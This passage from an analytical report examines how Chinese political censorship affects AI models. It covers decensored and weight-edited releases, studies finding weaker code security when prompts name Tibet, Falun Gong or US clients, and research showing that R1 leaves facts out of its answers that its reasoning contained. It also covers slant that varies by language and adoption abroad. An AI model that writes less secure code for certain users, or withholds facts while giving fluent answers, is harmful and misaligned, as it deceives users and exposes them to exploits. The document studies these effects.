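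Other companies report much the same. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes removing the weights responsible for the restrictions without harming either model's knowledge or reasoning. In October 2026 Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B whose weights it had edited directly. It tested both versions in Chinese on 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the original censored 98 answers and the edited version censored four. Those figures measure censorship rather than ability, and another language model did the grading. All these companies publish the modified models themselves, so they have an interest in finding no loss of ability.

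The unchanged scores still suggest that political post-training was not holding down R1's mathematics or reading, since removing the censorship improved neither. They also suggest that the political restraint is fairly separate from the model's other abilities, because a modest amount of extra training removed it and left them intact. Toner, Xiao and Ding feared in 2023 that developers could restrict a model only with blunt methods, which seems to have been wrong for R1.

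But we can't tell from the scores how capable R1 would have been if it had never been censored. If post-training had permanently damaged some skill, training on 40,000 political questions and answers probably wouldn't repair it. Perplexity's extra training could also have done a little harm that cancelled out a little good. And decensoring can't recover the documents that DeepSeek left out of pretraining, or the time its engineers spent on keyword lists and test questions.

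A better test would take a version of R1 from before any political post-training and train two copies of it, one with the political material and one without. Only DeepSeek could run that test on R1 itself.

### Do political words make code less secure?

Some security companies have found a more surprising kind of damage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested R1 on 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It used the downloaded model, so no service filter could interfere.

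CrowdStrike found serious vulnerabilities in 19 percent of R1's programs when the prompt mentioned no customer, and in 27.2 percent when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1's code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. It had often worked out a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing, so in those cases it evidently had the skill to do the task.

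The Tibet figure probably overstates the typical effect. It describes one very specific scenario, as Uren (2025) objected in a security newsletter. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed programs, where the baseline would predict about 48. The most striking of 121 results is also usually partly due to chance. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 programs. Its mistakes would bias the comparison only if they were more common for some customers than others.

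CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training on the party line led R1 to associate certain groups with something negative, which affected its behavior when those groups came up. CrowdStrike did not test this possible explanation. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere.

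In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models, reported a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It repeatedly had the model build the same web service, with user accounts and private notes, and changed only the sentence naming the client. It then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits, a more direct test than having another model judge them. The attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private notes, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

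Even when the prompt included security instructions, attackers could exploit 74 percent of the apps for the US contractor, compared with 59 percent of those for a neutral client.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria 2026), Hirundo's account of the work, reports that removing the model's alignment with the Communist Party closed all three gaps. That would be good evidence that political training caused them, except that in a further comparison the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo also chose this task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 in a small trial, so the effect looks larger than it would on a typical task. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

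Booz Allen got a similar result for Qwen3-Coder, but not for every Chinese model. In its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the prompt described the user as a US government agency. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by between 5 and 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Booz Allen calls this a snapshot from a single experiment and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

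All three companies have something to gain from these findings. CrowdStrike sells security software, Hirundo sells a service that repairs models like this one, and Booz Allen offers AI testing and wants Washington to ban Chinese models from government work. Their results agree well enough that the effect probably exists in some models, but its usual size is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to censorship. Chinese censors restrict discussion of Tibet and Falun Gong, but the Interim Measures do not forbid writing software for an American defence contractor. The model could have picked up the association with the contractor from ordinary text about rivalry between China and the United States, or from something about defence software in general.

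Even if censorship causes all of the damage, the damage appears when the prompt mentions particular customers or places. When CrowdStrike left those words out, it found R1 to be a very capable coding model. On ten other programming tasks, Hirundo's modified Qwen produced working apps about as often as the original, and attackers could exploit about the same share of them. Standard coding benchmarks rarely mention Tibet or the US Navy, so this effect is unlikely to explain much of the gap between Chinese and American models on those tests.

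### Does censored training data hold models back?

Censorship could harm general ability most during pretraining, which is also the stage with the least evidence. Chinese censors delete posts and close websites, and people who expect deletion avoid sensitive subjects. Because China blocks foreign sites such as Wikipedia, fewer people on the mainland write for them. Pan and Xu note that some kinds of information, such as reports of protests, are largely missing from the Chinese text that developers use.

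Much of what Chinese people write is also inside apps such as WeChat, where outside companies struggle to collect it. This leaves less Chinese text on the open web, but censorship is only partly the cause, because the companies that own the apps have commercial reasons not to share their data.

A shortage of Chinese text online need not make a model worse at mathematics or programming. Developers can train on English text, which is far more plentiful, and on computer code, which contains little that a censor would object to. Models also transfer much of what they learn between languages, so one that learns chemistry mostly from English can answer questions about it in Chinese. Developers can fill some of the remaining gaps through distillation or other uses of synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

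The amount of text that political filters remove is probably not the main problem either. If they took out 2 percent of a collection of ten trillion words, the developer would lose 200 billion words. It could replace them with other text, but not so easily with text on the same subjects. Any loss of capability should therefore be greatest in subjects such as modern Chinese history, law, journalism and sociology, which make up a small part of most benchmarks.

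Decensored models offer a rough way to check how much developers removed from the training data. Perplexity supplied R1 with new factual answers, so its success does not show what R1 had already learned. But Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) describes an edit that added no training data, and Interpretic also edited weights. If models modified in this way can accurately describe events that China censors, that information must have survived the filters. Interpretic cautions that a full answer may still be wrong, so someone would need to check the facts before drawing that conclusion.

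Censorship also increases state media's share of Chinese text by removing independent reporting. Waight and colleagues (Nature, 2026) found state-controlled media in the collections that developers use for training, and they trained a model further on state-scripted text. Before the extra training, the model's answers described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 state-scripted examples, its answers described China as democratic and used the party's term "people's democracy", according to Fortune (2026).

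American models are trained on the same Chinese web. Waight and colleagues could not retrain OpenAI's and Anthropic's private models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8 percent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides propaganda.

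The Chinese web would still be censored if Beijing repealed the Interim Measures, and American developers use it too. So the AI rules reduce the models' capability only through what Chinese developers filter out beyond that existing censorship. Chinese developers have easier access to Chinese text than their American rivals and may depend on it more, but they can also collect foreign pages, and the rules allow some unsuitable material in the data.

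No one appears to have published a measurement of how much this extra filtering reduces general ability. An experiment would be simple to design. A lab would train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one on data filtered to Chinese standards and one on unfiltered data, and compare them on mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge in both languages. A university could do this with a small model. Waight and colleagues came closest, but they measured political slant, and they further trained a finished model on propaganda instead of removing documents before training.

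## Does censorship cost Chinese models users abroad?

Censorship could put off foreign users even if it doesn't affect a model's coding or mathematics. A company that uses Qwen to sort support tickets may not care how the model describes Taiwan, but a newspaper or a foreign ministry probably would. How many users these models lose depends on how often people abroad run into the censorship and whether they would choose another model because of it.

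### What people abroad get when they ask

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That ratio doesn't show how often a user would encounter such narratives, because four times a small number can still be small. The announcement also quoted the Secretary of Commerce boasting that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's parent department clearly welcomed a result unflattering to DeepSeek.

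In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model. When asked about official talking points, the model agreed with an average of about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Its result in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These percentages are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had expanded its set of questions and narratives since September.

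If the language gap is real, most people abroad get milder censorship than Chinese speakers do. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin to over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Those tests used the companies' own chatbots, whose service filters may treat every language alike.

Later work supports CAISI's findings on language. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models. Most gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for the Chinese models. *Model Audit*, which accompanies the work by Waight and colleagues, reports an effect in the same direction for every commercial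 model they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A Chinese speaker in Singapore therefore can't avoid the slant entirely by switching to an American model, though the slant will probably be weaker.

Ozerov also found that telling the models that a company in the United States was using them generally made their answers less favourable to China. Running the Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both refusals and endorsements of official positions. An American company that gives a Chinese model English instructions and uses it as an agent should therefore see less censorship than someone chatting with it in Chinese.

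Some Chinese models criticise Beijing openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and human rights groups. But when Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, results sometimes changed substantially and the models more often reasoned about what the tester expected. The scores are therefore a rough guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use.

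The German AI company Aleph Alpha reported harsher results in September 2026. It put 967 hand-picked questions on sensitive subjects to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its grading system rated only 17 to 41 percent of the answers as balanced, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells AI to governments and companies that want to control their own systems, but it published its method and sample answers.

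Aleph Alpha's results look much worse than CAISI's 7 percent for Kimi in English, partly because Aleph Alpha counted evasions and refusals as failures, along with answers that repeated official doctrine. On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers. But when asked about censorship in the United States, for example, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

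European governments have noticed similar answers about their own affairs. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Estonian security and found that it hid key information and inserted Chinese propaganda. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* covers models from ten companies and describes subtle steering on religion, culture and international relations, as well as on the well-known forbidden subjects.

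### Refusals are obvious, but slanted answers may not be

Users who get a refusal know that the model is withholding something and can ask another model, but they may never find out that a fluent answer left out facts.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at the University of Southern California looked for such omissions in DeepSeek's R1, using more than 600 questions that Beijing would consider sensitive. They compared each question with R1's written reasoning and its final answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model evidently had the information and left it out.

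ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that fewer than 2 percent of the questions produced no answer, while more than 11 percent of the answers did not match the model's reasoning or the question. The second figure probably understates the slant, because the method can't detect a fact missing from both the answer and the reasoning.

Other tests found much higher refusal rates. DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's. The studies used different questions and versions of the model, and the Southern California figure counts only cases where R1 gave no answer, so the results don't show that DeepSeek became 30 times more likely to refuse.

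DeepSeek may also be unusual. Ozerov found that its latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Endorsing them may be better for business than refusing, since a user who gets an answer has no obvious reason to leave, but it is worse for anyone who relies on that answer.

Slant can also appear in work that isn't about politics. Ozerov found that in some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. These models included OpenAI's latest image model, so the problem isn't confined to Chinese products. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, and blamed training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen. Only about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples came from those models,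 so other causes may have contributed.

### Downloads, apps and revenue

People abroad either download a Chinese model's weights or use its developer's app or paid service. Chinese companies have done much better with downloads than with their own chatbots and subscriptions.

In the six months to August 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Zhang (2026) takes these figures from Hugging Face in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Other developers had built more than 100,000 models from Qwen by March, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and more than 300,000 by August, according to the Qwen team.

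Downloads are a poor measure of users, because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times. They can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with censorship. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, which was relatively uncensored in English, had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. This implies that gpt-oss was downloaded at least twice as often as R1 in its first month. R1's fame and the sizes of the models could easily explain these differences.

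Companies use the weights in their products. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China concluded in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. They also found much of this use hard to track, because anyone can download a model without a contract with its developer.

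Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the report. Over the preceding year, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, but its use of that model became public only after an outside developer identified it.

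Slanted answers could matter even in customer service. At Airbnb's volume, if one exchange in 1,000 touched on a subject such as Taiwan's status, Qwen would handle 80 such exchanges a day. Most guests wouldn't know that the assistant used a Chinese model, and Airbnb might not notice a slanted phrase unless someone complained.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Wide use of a developer's weights can still build its reputation and attract outside programmers to its models. Z.ai's product director told users that openness would enlarge the market for the company's paid business services. The House committees say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so developers may eventually earn money from more of this use.

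Direct sales look much weaker. ChinaFile reported in March 2026 that only about 0.1 percent of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek, based on data from more than 50,000 customers of the financial company Ramp. A partner at the venture capital firm a16z had said that 80 percent of startups approaching the firm used a Chinese open model. Both figures could be right, because a startup that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't need a subscription.

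Chinese companies are stronger in consumer apps as a whole. In August 2025, a16z counted 22 Chinese products among the 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users, and 19 were used mainly by people outside China. But the count includes every kind of generative AI app. Downloads of DeepSeek's own app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026).

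On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai were consistently among the ten most-used labs in the second half of 2025. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) reported that Chinese models were ahead by September. These rankings depend on whose traffic they count, and a marketplace's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model themselves.

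### Do users care?

ChinaFile argues that most users abroad don't care about the censorship. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models to answer questions such as "Where is my order?", not to discuss Tiananmen. Users of a DeepSeek forum complained about people who kept testing the censorship, and one wrote that China's internal affairs were none of their business. Anyone who does care can run the weights without the service's filter or use a decensored version.

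The forum comments are weak evidence, because people who rejected DeepSeek over censorship are less likely to post there. The House committees' findings are stronger evidence, because the committees reviewed companies' written responses and internal evaluation records. The committees had strong political reasons to highlight customers driven away by censorship, but they found companies choosing Chinese models for price, flexibility and performance.

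Price may explain much of this. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 and matched its score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Chinese models aren't always cheaper, though. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less.

An August 2026 article in East Asia Forum, which IANS summarises, takes the opposite view. It argues that generative AI is valuable because people can use it for open-ended conversation, which Beijing wants to control. It describes the resulting distrust as part of a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. As evidence, it cites the fall in DeepSeek's app downloads, large companies' preference for American providers, and government bans.

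The fall in DeepSeek's downloads is weak evidence that censorship costs Chinese models users abroad. DeepSeek was already censoring answers in January 2025, when its app became a sensation, so censorship alone can't explain why downloads later dropped. Users might have learned about the censorship and left, but R1's novelty also wore off and competitors improved. Ramp's economist told ChinaFile that some businesses tried DeepSeek and then moved to cheap, capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

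Large companies may prefer American providers for many reasons other than censorship, including existing contracts, technical support and worries about where their data goes. Some do seem to care about the political slant. Wang notes, citing the China Media Project, that foreign companies deploying a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to remove its bias, not always successfully, while others didn't try. Interest in decensored models continues. Most recently, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen retrained to reflect Western values. Such projects show that some people want different political answers and can get them while still using a Chinese model.

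### Why governments restrict the models

Government restrictions are the East Asia Forum article's best evidence that Chinese companies lose customers because of distrust. It is less clear that censorship causes this distrust, because the concerns officials cite would often remain without censorship.

| Action | Status | Main stated concern | Would the concern remain without censorship? | Source |
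|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek bans on government devices in Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and parts of the US government | in force | data security | yes | ChinaFile |
| Germany's attempt to have DeepSeek removed from app stores | request to Apple and Google | illegal transfer of personal data to China | yes | ChinaFile |
| Ban on Chinese models in US federal systems and contract work | recommended by House committees | dependence on China and security risks | mostly | Bot Mutiny |
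| Estonian intelligence warning about DeepSeek | warning | hidden information and propaganda | no | CEPA |
| Swedish study of Chinese models | research | exposure to official narratives | no | Swedish Psychological Defence Agency |

The restrictions already in force are based mainly on data security. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' personal data in China, and it would presumably still do so if Beijing dropped its rules on political speech. The House committees' comparisons also suggest that security is the main concern. They liken Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which Washington restricted even though neither product generates answers that could be censored.

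American lawmakers mention censorship alongside other complaints. An earlier House report accused DeepSeek of covertly aligning its answers with party propaganda, sending Americans' data to China and copying American models, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. When the House committees began questioning Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026, they cited data security, censorship and alleged distillation, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports. Because lawmakers raised these complaints together, it is unclear whether censorship alone would have led to an investigation.

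The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal work goes further than the data-security bans, because it would apply even to models run on American servers that send nothing to China. One reason the committees give is the research linking political prompts to insecure code. If political training causes those flaws, censorship could indirectly cost Chinese developers sales. But the ban would apply to models developed in China, so it would probably still cover a decensored copy of Qwen.

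Censorship and data security are also harder for buyers to separate than the table implies, because both worries come from the Chinese state's power over the company. Someone who watches DeepSeek's chatbot delete an answer about Xi Jinping has seen a small example of that power, and may then be less willing to trust the company with customer records. Censorship could therefore add to fears that officials later describe as data security concerns, though none of the evidence measures how much.

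No published survey seems to have asked companies whether they rejected a Chinese model because of its political answers, and none of the bans above gives censorship as its only reason. A marketplace could get some evidence of censorship's effect on demand by offering an original model and a decensored copy at the same price, though the comparison would miss buyers who refuse any Chinese model.

Censorship probably matters most to newsrooms, schools and governments, whose work often involves politics. It would matter more to other buyers if they had an equally good and cheap alternative. In the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that wanted to run its own model therefore usually had to give up some performance to avoid the censorship. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most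 of its Chinese models almost immediately, which suggests some companies could switch quickly if a better option appeared.
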